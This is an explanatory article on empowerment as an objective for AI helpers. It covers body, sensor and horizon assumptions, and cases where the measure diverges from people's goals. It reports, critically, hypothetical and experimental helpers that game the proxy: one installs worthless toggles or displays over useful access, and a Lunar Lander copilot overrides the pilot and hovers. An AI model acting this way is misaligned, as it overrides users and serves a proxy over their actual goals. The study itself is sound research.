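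Salge and colleagues also estimated, at each turn, how many places an agent with another body could have reached from the builder's position. In typical runs, the other two bodies had fewer options in the climber's finished world than the climber did, and the flyer's world suited the others badly. But the non-climber had fewer options in the world it built than either of the others would have had there. For about 100 turns, the climber's unfinished world happened to suit the flyer as well.

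All three agents had an exact model of their own body, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of a wrong model. But the controller fits the world to whatever body the model describes, so a helper with the wrong model of a person would probably reshape their home for a body they don't have. For example, a ramp takes up more floor than two steps do. A helper that wrongly believes the person can climb would compute that replacing the ramp with steps frees some floor without limiting what the person can do. The score would rise with every alteration of this kind, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. With an accurate model, the same kind of search can be useful. In another of the experiments, the climber bridged a stream of lava that cut it off from most of its world.

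Watching the person would only partly correct the error. Empowerment counts what people could do, including things they never do. The non-climber's score, for instance, included places it could have dug down to, although it usually stayed on the surface. So if somebody never uses the steps, the helper still can't tell whether they are unable to or don't want to. An accurate score can also include places the person can't return from. A wheelchair user may be able to roll down a kerb but not get back up, and the score still counts the road below. Salge and colleagues point to an existing variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only states from which the agent can return to its starting state.

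### Measuring what a body can do

Robotics researchers have begun to replace assumptions about users' bodies with measurements. Lagomarsino and Tassi (2025) write in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* that most collaborative robots assume an able-bodied user, even when they adapt to the user's limb lengths. Their own robot, which hands objects to people, models the user with eight joint angles, one in the spine and seven in the arm. Each joint has a severity score between 0 (full function) and 1 (complete impairment), which can come from a clinical assessment. A higher score narrows the joint's modeled range around its starting position. If a healthy elbow bends from 0 to 140 degrees and starts at 60, a severity of 0.5 leaves a range of about 30 to 100 degrees. The robot then looks for a handover point that the person can reach within these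 limits.

If the person moves a joint further than expected during the handover, the model widens the joint's assumed range of motion, but no rule narrows that range if the original assessment was too generous. The robot can therefore detect that it has underestimated the person's abilities more easily than that it has overestimated them.

Lagomarsino and Tassi also warn about "learned non-use", in which people gradually stop using an impaired arm and its condition gets worse. A robot that always compensates for the arm can contribute to this. If a helper underestimates someone's reach and fetches everything from a shelf for them, they could eventually lose the ability to reach it, which would make the estimate correct. To avoid this, the robot spares badly impaired joints but has the person use the mobility they still have. Lagomarsino and Tassi tested it on people with simulated elbow arthritis,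 shoulder arthritis or a blocked wrist, and their preliminary results indicate that it can keep handovers within the reduced range of motion.

To avoid measuring each new user in a motion-capture laboratory, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, trained a neural network to predict which positions of the right arm a person can reach unaided, using scores from two standard occupational therapy tests. For the training data, 11 participants moved with and without resistance bands that imitated three common patterns of impairment. One recording was lost, leaving 43 combinations of participant and condition, which the researchers treated as separate users. In simulated care tasks and a study with a real robot, the predictions helped the robot give effective assistance while leaving more of the movement to the user.

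A care robot that helps someone dress needs to avoid both overestimating and underestimating the person's reach. If it overestimates, it holds the sleeve where they can't get their arm into it, and if it underestimates, it does work they could have done themselves. Liu and colleagues assess the network's predictions with a single coefficient that combines the two kinds of error. A helper that computed empowerment from these predictions would need each error rate separately, because positions wrongly marked as reachable inflate the empowerment estimate and positions wrongly marked as unreachable deflate it.

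Both projects measure something that an empowerment calculation needs, though neither computes empowerment. The evidence for real patients is still indirect. Liu and colleagues' participants were all aged 20 to 30. An occupational therapist confirmed that the bands limited movement realistically, but bands don't reproduce pain or the difference between good and bad days.

### Predicting what the other agent will do

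Two demonstrations show that assumptions about which of the available actions another agent will take can also change an empowerment map. In both, the map shows the empowerment of the robot or companion rather than the person's, so neither measures how an error in those assumptions would distort the person's own score.

Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down for safety whenever a human is too close, so its empowerment is zero in a zone around the human. They mapped the robot's empowerment twice for the same room, each time predicting the human's next three steps from 2,000 random trajectories, and changed only the assumed distribution of those steps. With a more accurate prediction, in which the human tends to walk towards the upper left, the zone of low empowerment shifted in that direction. The contrast between good and bad positions also became sharper, because the human's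 movements added less uncertainty to the outcome of the robot's actions. Close to the human, the robot could then keep more of its empowerment by staying on the side they were walking away from.

The other demonstration is the dungeon companion of Guckelsberger and colleagues. The companion at first treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so it assigned about the same probability to the player shooting it as to the player stepping in any given direction. It therefore tended to stay out of the player's line of fire, which is a problem for a companion meant to protect the player.

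The "trust" assumption removes a player action from the prediction if the probability that it would reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero exceeds a set threshold. The companion compares its empowerment immediately before and after the player's turn, so that it doesn't attribute an enemy's damage to the player. Actions with only a small risk of killing the companion stay in the prediction, since they might help the player a great deal. Adding the trust assumption made staying near the player more attractive. The assumption matters only when the companion is close to death, because otherwise a single action can't reduce its empowerment to zero.

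Removing an action from the player's repertoire raised the companion's score here. Losing actions can never raise an agent's own capacity, but the player's shots are part of the companion's surroundings, and a less dangerous environment leaves the companion more options. The calculation of the player's own empowerment still allows the player to shoot the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. They suggest that later versions learn what players actually do, which would replace both the equal probabilities and the trust rule.

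### How far ahead to look

The horizon is also an assumption about the person, because how far they can get in a given time depends on how fast they move. On open floor, someone who can take ten steps within the horizon can reach 221 cells, which is 7.79 bits of empowerment. Someone who moves half as fast can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. If the helper assumes the faster pace, it overestimates the slower person's empowerment by almost two bits.

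The definition of empowerment doesn't fix the right horizon. Salge and Polani call it the "central free parameter" of the calculation, and the choice can determine what the helper does. In a well-equipped kitchen with its door closed, a person might be able to reach eight places within two steps and still only eight within ten. Beside a lift, they might reach four within two steps and 60 within ten. A helper using a two-step horizon would bring them to the kitchen, while one using a ten-step horizon would bring them to the lift. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) also says that short-term and long-term empowerment usually lead to different actions.

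With a short horizon, a helper may respond late to a slow threat. In the last block-world experiment by Salge and colleagues, lava starts in one corner and spreads over the ground every five turns. The agent looks 15 actions ahead, and at first its choices hardly change because the lava cuts off few of the places it can reach. It reacts only once its options shrink noticeably. No agent died in about 50 runs, but the most common result was an agent left on a small island in the lava, sometimes a single block where it stood and did nothing. Agents that dug tunnels kept more freedom of movement. A longer horizon might have led more agents to prepare in time, but the experiment used only the 15-action horizon.

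Learned non-use develops over weeks or months. A helper that looks only a few seconds or minutes ahead would calculate no loss from doing everything for the person, because their arm will still work a minute later.

### A person who reacts along the way

The usual calculation also assumes that people choose a whole sequence of actions in advance and carry it out without responding to what they see. Suppose a building has two lifts that both go to the café and the garden. In one, the upper button is for the café and the lower one is for the garden. In the other, the buttons are reversed. Either lift is equally likely to come. Someone who decides which button to press before seeing the labels is equally likely to end up in either place, so the calculation gives them zero bits of empowerment. But a person who reads the labels first can choose where to go, so they have 1 bit.

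Engineers call the fixed sequence open-loop control and the version with reactions closed-loop control. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes the original definition of empowerment as one for open-loop agents and credits Capdepuy with extending it to agents that react. The extension replaces mutual information with directed information:

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

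At each step, directed information counts the information that the actions so far carry about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already reveal. Ordinary mutual information would also count the influence of states on actions, such as the effect of rain on whether people put up umbrellas. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) gives a recursion for computing directed information one step at a time.

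Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that closed-loop capacity is never below open-loop capacity. A person who can react to what happens can also ignore it and follow any fixed sequence of actions. Using an open-loop model of a person therefore has the same kind of effect as leaving out some of their actions, in that it can lower the empowerment estimate but not raise it.

In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra found large differences between agents that saw their surroundings while moving and agents that did not, in grid worlds where random pushes disturbed them. In an open 10 × 10 grid, an agent that saw its surroundings learned to reach about 15 distinguishable places in 20 steps, while one that did not learned to reach about four. In a larger world with four rooms, the numbers were about 46 and five in 25 steps. These are estimates of what trained agents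 learned to do, not exact capacities. In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani had expected the difference to be small in most situations. Without chance events, an agent has nothing to react to.

Gregor and colleagues also built a world in which the open-loop calculation gives the wrong place the highest value. A narrow corridor leads to an open square with cells in two alternating colours, like a chessboard. Only left and right moves are safe on one colour, and only up and down moves are safe on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment, computed exactly for sequences of one to six actions, is highest in the corridor. In the square, it is low and falls as the sequences get longer. An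 agent that can see the cells can always choose a safe move, and the square offers it far more options.

Gregor and colleagues illustrate this with a city. People walk and drive through traffic quite safely, but almost anyone who fixed all their movements in advance would be hit by a car. This suggests that a helper using an open-loop model would overprotect people. It would treat a busy street as a place where they lose nearly all their options, and might prefer to keep them in a quiet room. Guckelsberger and colleagues' companion also assumes that the player fixes their actions in advance, but only two at a time. Helpers that learn from records of what people do, such as Myers and colleagues', are less affected because the records include people's reactions.

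A closed-loop calculation can instead overestimate a person's influence, because it takes the maximum over every possible way of reacting, however fast or complicated. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as the most generous measure of that influence. Someone slow to step back from the kerb gets the same score as someone quick, unless the helper builds the delay into its model. The calculation also assumes that the person notices everything they would need to react to, including a car coming from behind.

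## Wrong or enriched senses

Perception affects empowerment before a person acts, since someone who doesn't hear the car behind them can't step out of its way, however quick they are. It also matters afterwards, because empowerment counts two outcomes as different only if the person can tell them apart. Sharper senses can therefore raise a person's computed empowerment but never lower it, whether the model wrongly credits them with those senses or a helper provides them, for example by putting up a display. The score is wrong in the first case and right in the second, though even then the person may be no better off.

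### Why a finer sensor never lowers the score

Let A be the person's actions, W the state of the world afterwards and S what the person then senses. Let S′ be a coarser reading that anyone could work out from S alone, perhaps with some randomness added. S might be a temperature in degrees, for instance, and S′ just "hot" or "cold". According to the data-processing inequality, no such processing can add information about the actions:

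I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S) ≤ I(A; W)

The proof is short. One can split the information that S and S′ together carry about A in two ways:

I(A; S, S′) = I(A; S) + I(A; S′ | S) = I(A; S′) + I(A; S | S′)

Someone who already knows S learns nothing more about the actions from S′, so I(A; S′ | S) is zero. Since I(A; S | S′) can't be negative, I(A; S) is at least as large as I(A; S′).

This is true for every choice of action probabilities, so it is also true for the capacity. The probabilities that maximize mutual information with the coarse sensor give at least as much with the fine sensor, and other probabilities may give more.

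A sensor is "finer" in this sense only if the old reading can still be worked out from the new one. If someone loses their hearing and regains their sight, their capacity may go up or down. It may also go either way if a new alert makes them miss the doorbell, because they have exchanged one perception for another. But a helper that only adds the alert to its list of the person's sensors will compute that the alert can't reduce their capacity.

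When people react to what they perceive, their actions depend on earlier sensor readings, and the inequality no longer applies in this form. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues run into this problem with the chain from a person's goal to their actions to what happens, so they use a version of the inequality for directed information. A finer sensor still can't lower the capacity, because a person who perceives more can ignore the extra detail.

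### A box that the agent can push but not see

Klyubin and colleagues varied the agent's senses as well as its strength in their grid with a box in the middle. An agent that can push the box but senses only its own position has the same five-step empowerment everywhere, as if the box weren't there. If it can also sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box because it can tell more world states apart, even though it can bring about only the same states as before.

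Suppose the agent stands just west of the box. If it senses only its own position, its two-step empowerment is the usual 3.70 bits, for 13 reachable cells. But it can reach three of those cells either with or without moving the box. For example, it can end where it started by staying put, or by stepping east and back, which leaves the box one cell further east. If the agent also senses the box, it can distinguish 16 outcomes, and its empowerment is exactly 4 bits.

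If the agent can't push the box, the map is the same whether or not the box is visible, because the box is in the same place whatever the agent does. So a helper's mistake about what a person can see distorts this kind of score only when the person can influence the thing the helper is mistaken about. If the helper wrongly believes that the person can see a movable box, it will bring them closer to the box for no benefit.

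### Perceptions the person doesn't have

The easiest sensor model for a helper to use is the whole state of its own simulator. Early work on empowerment took a similar approach with simulated agents. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment then measures an agent's influence on the world in general rather than on the part it can perceive. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list full observability among the limitations of their results. A robot could instead use its own cameras and range finders as a model of a person's senses, but Salge and Polani point out that robots usually perceive the world very differently from humans.

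A helper that overestimates what a person can perceive can overlook help they need. Suppose a dial with 16 positions, the lowest of which is off, sets the speed of a fan in the loft. The person is downstairs and can hear only whether the fan is running, so the dial gives them 1 bit. A helper that reads the speed from its simulator and assumes the person perceives it too will compute log₂ 16, or 4 bits. It will then prefer a room with this dial to one where the person could choose between eight places, which gives 3 bits. For the same reason, it will compute that a speed display would add nothing.

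With a rich enough sensor model, the score stops distinguishing between situations. In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different reading, wherever the agent is. With five possible actions and five steps, there are 3,125 sequences, so the agent would have 11.61 bits of empowerment whether it was on open floor or in a locked cupboard. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything see no structure in the world. A simulator that logs the person's inputs as part of its state would have the same effect. For the same reason, remembering how you set the dial can't count as perceiving its effect, or the dial would score 4 bits even if it weren't connected to anything.

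A helper can also overestimate what people know before they act. For example, a switch at the top of the cellar stairs might toggle a light that can't be seen from there. Someone who thinks the light is equally likely to be on or off has no control over whether they will find it on when they go down, so their empowerment is zero bits. If they could see the light first, they would have 1 bit, which is what a helper will compute if it starts from the true state of the light. Salge and colleagues show that perfect knowledge of the current state gives the highest value, but that less knowledge can be enough, because the agent only has to distinguish between situations in which its actions have different effects.

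For continuous quantities such as position, the estimate also depends on how precisely a person perceives them. One crude method is to divide the range into bins and treat all values in a bin as the same. Salge, Glackin and Polani warn that the edges of the bins can create spurious empowerment. Suppose a model rounds positions to whole metres, and a person can move 0.2 metres either way or stay put. At 1.0 metres, all three results round to 1, so the person has zero bits. At 1.5 metres, one result rounds to 1 and the other two round to 2, so the person appears to have 1 bit. This would be correct for someone who perceived only whole metres. For anyone else, a helper that moved them to the edge of a bin would raise the estimate without giving them more control.

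The estimate also depends on the number of bins. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, had a Sony AIBO robot dog tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds and measure the distance to whatever was in front of it. They recorded 1,000 of these actions and sorted the angles and distances into bins of equal size. The same recording gave between 0.52 and 2.03 bits, depending on how many bins they used.

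Another approach is to assume that the person's reading contains Gaussian noise. Some noise is necessary, because a simulated person who could read positions to unlimited precision could have infinite capacity. If P is the largest variance that the person's actions can give the reading, and N is the variance of the noise, then

C = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

At a signal-to-noise ratio P/N of 15, the capacity is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Halving the noise's standard deviation divides its variance by four, so the ratio rises to 60 and the capacity to 2.97 bits. Each further halving adds almost one more bit, without limit. If the person's eyesight is worse than the model assumes, the helper's estimate is too high. With twice the assumed standard deviation, the ratio is only 3.75, and the person has 1.12 bits instead of the 2 that the helper computed. These figures assume that all the noise is in the person's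 reading and none is in the world.

### Displays, alerts and readouts

Now suppose the helper's model of the person is accurate, and the helper installs a display downstairs that shows the position of the dial. The person's actual empowerment rises from 1 bit to 4, although nothing else in the house changes. To add 3 bits by opening doors, the helper would have to give them access to eight times as many places. If installing a display is easier, a helper that maximises empowerment will usually do that instead.

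Whether the display helps depends on what the person uses the fan for. Someone who grows seedlings in the loft may need a particular speed, and the display lets them check that they have set it. Someone who just wants to get rid of stale air gets the same score, but for them the extra 3 bits are inflation, because they measure control over a detail that none of their goals requires.

The problem is clearer if the wire between the dial and the fan is cut. The display still shows the dial's position, so the person still has 4 bits. The computed gain from installing the display rises from 3 bits to 4, because without it the person couldn't perceive any effect of turning the dial. Each of the 16 actions leads to its own reading whether or not the fan works, so the table of probabilities from which the helper calculates the capacity is the same in both cases, apart from the names of the readings.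 No calculation that uses only this table can tell a useful display from one attached to a dial that no longer controls the fan.

Glasses or a magnifier can have the same effect on a continuous reading. If they halve the noise in the Gaussian example, the person really gains nearly 1 bit of empowerment. That gain is valuable for threading a needle, but not for seeing exactly where one has put down a crumb.

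Some of the most useful displays may score badly. A sign at a bus stop shows when the next bus will come, but passengers can't influence that. In the usual calculation with fixed action sequences, adding the arrival time to what they sense at the end raises their empowerment no more than seeing an immovable box does. To count the sign's benefit, the helper has to include what passengers know before they choose, or let them react to what they see along the way. A passenger who knows the bus is ten minutes away can decide whether to fetch a coffee, knowing whether they would still catch the bus.

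The experiment with the robot dog shows this kind of benefit on a small scale. For half of the recording, a book stood in front of the robot. When the calculation took into account whether the book was there, the range of empowerment values rose from 0.52–2.03 bits to 0.61–2.15. Klyubin and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to build a two-state memory from the robot's own actions and sensor readings. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find a memory nearly as useful as that knowledge. Although the robot could not move the book, it benefited from knowing what a given tilt of its head would lead to.

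An alert about something the person can't control can therefore be worth more to them than a detailed readout of their own actions but score lower. This depends partly on whether the helper models the person's reactions, but the display on the disconnected dial scores its full 4 bits even when the model includes them.

### Choosing which perceptions count

One remedy is to compute empowerment from only part of an agent's sensor input, as Salge, Glackin and Polani suggest. If the agent should concentrate on getting around, for example, the calculation can use only its location sensor. They did this in their block world, where the agent knew the exact state of the world but its score counted only final positions. A helper that modeled a person's senses this way would gain nothing from installing the fan display.

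Here the designer decides what is relevant before the helper meets the person. Leaving out a sensor can only lower the computed capacity, so this remedy removes inflation, but it can also remove real abilities. If only location counts, a helper can unplug a person's radio to free a socket without lowering the person's score. The laser simulation of Salge and Polani also counted only the person's position, so it would miss the same kind of loss in a furnished room.

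A second approach is to penalise each sensor. Klyubin and colleagues used a small penalty when they evolved sensors for an agent on an infinite grid. A source at the centre of the grid emits a signal that weakens with distance, and the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Its sensor has up to 20 sampling points at fixed positions around the agent, and the reading is the point where the signal is strongest. A sensor's fitness is the agent's four-step empowerment minus the penalty for each sampling point.

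The search began with five random sensors. In each generation, each sensor produced five offspring, with sampling points added or removed at random, and the best five of the parents and offspring survived. Klyubin and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 generations at least ten times for each starting position. When the agent started up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact blobs of points that roughly captured the agent's position relative to the source. When it started 12 or more cells away, the best sensors were arcs that captured only the direction of the source. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, but a sensor had at most 20 possible readings and so could provide at most 4.32 bits. The search therefore selected which differences in position the agent would perceive, and the best selection depended on where the agent started.

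The researchers chose the source, the form of the sensor, the maximum number of points and the penalty, though they did not set the search to look for location or direction. They meant the penalty to favour the more economical of two sensors that were otherwise about equally good, and they call its exact value arbitrary. Salge and colleagues report that with such a penalty, some sensors reliably disappeared while others provided enough empowerment to outweigh it.

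A penalty for each display would discourage a helper from installing clutter, but the helper would then choose displays by how many bits they add rather than how useful they are. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 bits. The helper would reject an indicator that shows whether the person has locked the front door, which adds at most 1 bit, but install the display on the disconnected dial, which adds 4. The penalty also wouldn't correct mistaken assumptions about the person's existing senses. In the evolution experiment, the agent actually had whatever sensor the search produced. If a helper ran the same search on its model of a person, it would find senses that suit the house, which may not be the ones the person has.

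Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write the choice of sensors as a matrix C. If X is the agent's future state, the calculation uses only Y = CX, plus assumed observation noise to keep the capacity finite. A row of C might pick out a pendulum's angle and ignore its speed. If C is the identity matrix, the agent senses the whole state. C can also set how much each perception counts, because its entries needn't be zeros and ones. Since the assumed noise stays the same, doubling a row has the same effect as halving the noise in that reading. In the earlier Gaussian example, this would raise the score from 2 bits to nearly 3.

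In both of their simulated settings, Shah and colleagues set the matrix to select each agent's angle. In one setting, an elastic tendon connects two motorised pendulums. When the right pendulum acts to raise the left one's empowerment, the left pendulum can reach the upright position over a much wider range of motor strengths than when each acts for itself. In the other setting, agents move in a flock, and the angle is each agent's heading. When 99 agents act to raise the empowerment of one leader, they line up with one another while the leader moves in the opposite direction. The leader's computed empowerment increases, but by this measure, helping the leader means only giving it more control over its heading.

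Shah and colleagues say that the choice of sensor affects group behaviour. When every agent in their flock maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximise the number of different views they could see stay together and head the same way. The two models also differ in their dynamics and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors. The researchers chose the matrix here too, and the altruistic agents used the other agent's matrix without having to infer it.

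A helper could instead ask the person which perceptions should count. The person could say that the temperature of a room matters to them without saying how warm they want it, so the helper wouldn't need to learn all their goals. But it would still need to learn some of what they care about, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. In all these experiments, the agents were simulated and the researchers chose which perceptions counted.

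## Options that serve no goal

People can also have real control over things they have no use for. Suppose a helper installs a panel of switches, each of which only lights a small lamp. The switches work and the person can see the lamps, so the helper is right to credit the person with this control.

The helper computes capacity from a table of probabilities that doesn't include how much anyone cares about each outcome. Without noise, every outcome that the person can bring about and recognise therefore counts equally. Someone who can go to any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If they also have time to set three lamp switches, there are eight possible lamp settings for each room, which makes 32 outcomes and 5 bits.

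This calculation accounts for how reliably an action works but not for how much its result matters. If a job application succeeds half the time, the choice between applying and not applying is worth 0.32 bits, the same as the faulty two-button box. A lamp switch that always works is worth 1 bit, about three times as much.

### How much an outcome reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a quantity that does refer to goals. In their setting, a person has one of N possible goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. The helper knows the list of possible goals but not which one the person has. Both can see the whole state of the world, and the sequence of states that follows is the trajectory, ξ. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory:

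Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ)

Goal revelation is the average number of bits an onlooker learns about a person's goal by watching what happens, if the onlooker at first considers all N goals equally likely. With four goals, it is at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. It is zero if the person would act the same way whatever they wanted, or if their actions change nothing.

An onlooker may also learn less than the maximum about an agent's goal because several goals lead to the same behaviour, or because chance makes the results of different behaviours hard to tell apart. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of observable behaviour, the onlooker can learn at most 1 bit. Even when the onlooker learns the maximum, the agent may not achieve its goal. Someone who walks to a shop and finds it closed has revealed where they wanted to go, and a lift that consistently takes people to the wrong floor can reveal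 as much about where they wanted to go as one that works.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The floor exists because an onlooker can simply guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If no trajectory satisfies two goals at once, this guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, converts that success rate into a minimum number of bits. In the simplest case, where c is the average probability of attaining a goal and is at least 1/N, the floor is

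B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1)

Here h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. For four goals, the floor is 2 bits if people always succeed, 1.37 bits if they succeed 90% of the time, and zero if they succeed 25% of the time, which is no better than chance. The general version of the floor rises with individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of what a person can attain.

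The next inequality holds because a goal affects the world only through what the person does, so what happens can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The proof again uses directed information. The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

These inequalities allow a person's empowerment to far exceed the influence they can use for their goals. A person with one of four goals can use at most 2 bits of influence to pursue it, however much empowerment they have. People's goals also tend to be few and coarse compared with the detail in the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A helper that maximises empowerment can therefore keep adding influence that the person will never use for any goal.

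### Nine bits and four locked rooms

Proposition 2 in the same paper applies this to a helper choosing between two actions. The person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and a board of seven on/off toggles. Each of the four possible goals is to enter a particular room. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. Once in a room, the person stays there. The helper can either make the toggles work and keep the rooms locked, or open the rooms and freeze the toggles.

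Suppose the helper chooses the toggles. At each step, the person can flip any of the seven or leave the board alone, since trying a locked door has the same result as waiting. That makes eight distinguishable results per step and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible trajectories over three steps, so the person has 9 bits of empowerment. But a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying a locked door and never gets in. The trajectory is the same whichever room they want, so it doesn't show which one that is.

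If the helper opens the rooms instead, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step. That gives 12 trajectories, and waiting throughout is a 13th, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. A person who wants to enter a room goes straight in, so an onlooker learns which of the four goals they had.

| | Toggles work, rooms locked | Rooms open, toggles frozen |
|---|---|---|
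| Empowerment | 9 bits | about 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Probability of attaining the goal | 0 | 1 |

A helper that maximises empowerment will choose the toggles by a margin of about 5.30 bits, even if its model of the person's actions, senses and surroundings is perfect.

With m toggles, N rooms and T steps, the board gives T log₂ (m + 1) bits and the open rooms give log₂ (NT + 1). The board gives more whenever there are more toggles than rooms. The difference grows with the horizon, because each extra step multiplies the number of possible flip sequences but adds only one more time at which the agent can enter a room. Over ten steps, the board gives 30 bits and the rooms give 5.36.

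The person could use the toggles to send a message, for instance by flipping the third one to show that they want the third room. Goal revelation could then reach 2 bits, but the room would still be locked.

These scores count whole trajectories, whereas Klyubin and colleagues' original definition counts only final states. Under that definition, the board still leads, but by less. Three steps can leave the toggles in 64 arrangements, which gives 6 bits. With the rooms open, the person can end up in any of five places, which gives 2.32 bits. Over longer horizons, the board's score can't exceed 7 bits, because seven toggles have only 128 arrangements.

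The example depends on making the helper choose between opening the rooms and leaving the toggles working. If it could do both, the person would have 804 possible trajectories, or 9.65 bits, so a helper that maximised empowerment would do both. But if it had to make these changes one at a time, it might still leave the rooms until later, because with seven toggles working, opening all four rooms adds 0.65 bits, while installing two more toggles adds 0.97. Worthless options do the most harm when they compete with useful ones for the helper's time, the person's money or space in the house.

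### Is the example contrived?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the toggle board to separate empowerment from attainment, so it shows that the two can diverge but not how often they do. They also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, that were not designed to make the two diverge. In every state, the person chooses one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. All five outcomes are possible goals, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

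The four quantities came in the proven order in all 50,000 states. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits per state, of which 0.497 bits, or 85%, was goal revelation. The floor guaranteed a little over half of that revelation. An onlooker needed 2.32 bits to identify a goal and, on average, missed 1.687 of them because of chance. Two goals led to the same action in a third of the states, but on average this accounted for only another 0.138 missed bits.

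In 57.8% of environments, the state with the highest capacity also had the highest revelation. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make it sound by comparing it to a coin flip. The disagreements also tended to be mild, since the state with the highest revelation had, on average, more capacity than about 98% of the states in its environment. The published results don't include the reverse figure, the revelation in the state with the most capacity, which is needed to judge a helper that maximises capacity.

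The rank correlation between capacity and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and 12 actions. Revelation and the floor had the same best state in 41.8% of environments, less often than capacity and revelation did.

So capacity is a reasonable guide when every outcome is something a person might want. But the simulation leaves out worthless outcomes, so it can't show how common toggle boards are in real homes or on real computers. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding worthless outcomes can reduce the agreement between capacity and revelation to zero.

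### The case for empowering people anyway

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that a safe AI can simply empower people, without a detailed model of human values. He bases this on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals want many of the same things along the way, such as money, health and knowledge. An AI that provides these things will be useful to almost anyone. It also avoids locking in a person's present values, which may be wrongly described or about to change.

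In the discussion below the post, Cannell puts the claim as a formula. Let V(wₜ) be the value that a person places on the state of the world at time t, and let P(wₜ) be the power they have in it. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much each further step into the future counts. As β approaches 1,

best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

Someone patient enough would make roughly the same plans whether they pursued power or what they valued. Cannell expects this to hold for a wide class of values in realistic environments.

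Mazes offer some support. Klyubin and colleagues found that the cells of their maze with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to the other cells, so a person starting from one of them usually has a short way to go. A helper could therefore bring someone there without asking where they are heading, provided that any cell might be the destination and that the maze's layout just beyond the horizon is similar to its layout within it.

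The formula fails on the toggle board because a person who values only the rooms gets nothing from the toggles, however patient they are, while their empowerment grows with every step the helper looks ahead. Cannell's argument works for money because people can exchange it for many other things, but the toggles lead only to more toggles. It therefore matters how much of the influence a helper can offer resembles money rather than toggles. A helper that searches for the easiest way to add bits of empowerment will tend to find the toggles.

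Cannell discusses a related problem, which is that an agent that maximises influence over its own sensor readings might settle for a mirror or a computer command that repeats whatever the agent types. He suggests measuring influence over the state of the world instead. That would deal with the mirror and most superfluous displays, but the toggles' positions are part of the state of the world, so influence over them would still count.

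### Landing the craft

People also give up options on purpose, as when they spend their savings or sign a contract. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, their Lunar Lander copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft in the air can still go in many directions, and landing gives up those options to get the pilot where they want to be. One reader of Cannell's post objected more generally that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources but never spend them. Cannell agreed that long-term thinking favours saving and investing over spending.

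A longer horizon partly solves this problem. Hovering burns fuel, and a helper that looks far enough ahead will calculate that the craft must land before the tank is empty, because a crash would end all the pilot's options. If there is a long mission on the ground, landing safely may even keep the most options open.

But suppose there are two landing sites, the pilot can't take off again, and 100 places are within reach of each site on foot. With a horizon long enough to include the walk, a pilot in the air can end up in any of 200 places, which gives 7.64 bits. After landing at the left-hand site, they can reach only 100, which gives 6.64 bits. Landing therefore reduces the pilot's empowerment by 1 bit while there is enough fuel to reach either site. The helper will no longer hover forever, but it still has a reason to delay the landing, even if the pilot has wanted the left-hand site from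 the start.

A longer horizon can make a program less likely to commit to one option. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested this in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, using a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes. A box blocks a doorway and the player has no goal. The program chooses four-step action sequences based on what the player could still do in the steps that follow. When it evaluated three further steps, about 95% of the chosen sequences moved the box, either to one side or through the doorway. When it evaluated five, 93% left the box blocking the doorway, with the player standing right below it. From there, the player could still push the box either way and could reach 38 states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the doorway.

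This program was maximising its own options, but a helper that applied the same rule to someone else's options might leave their doorway blocked to preserve their choice of how to unblock it. Very long horizons also bring back the problem of the 10 × 10 maze, where every cell had the same score.

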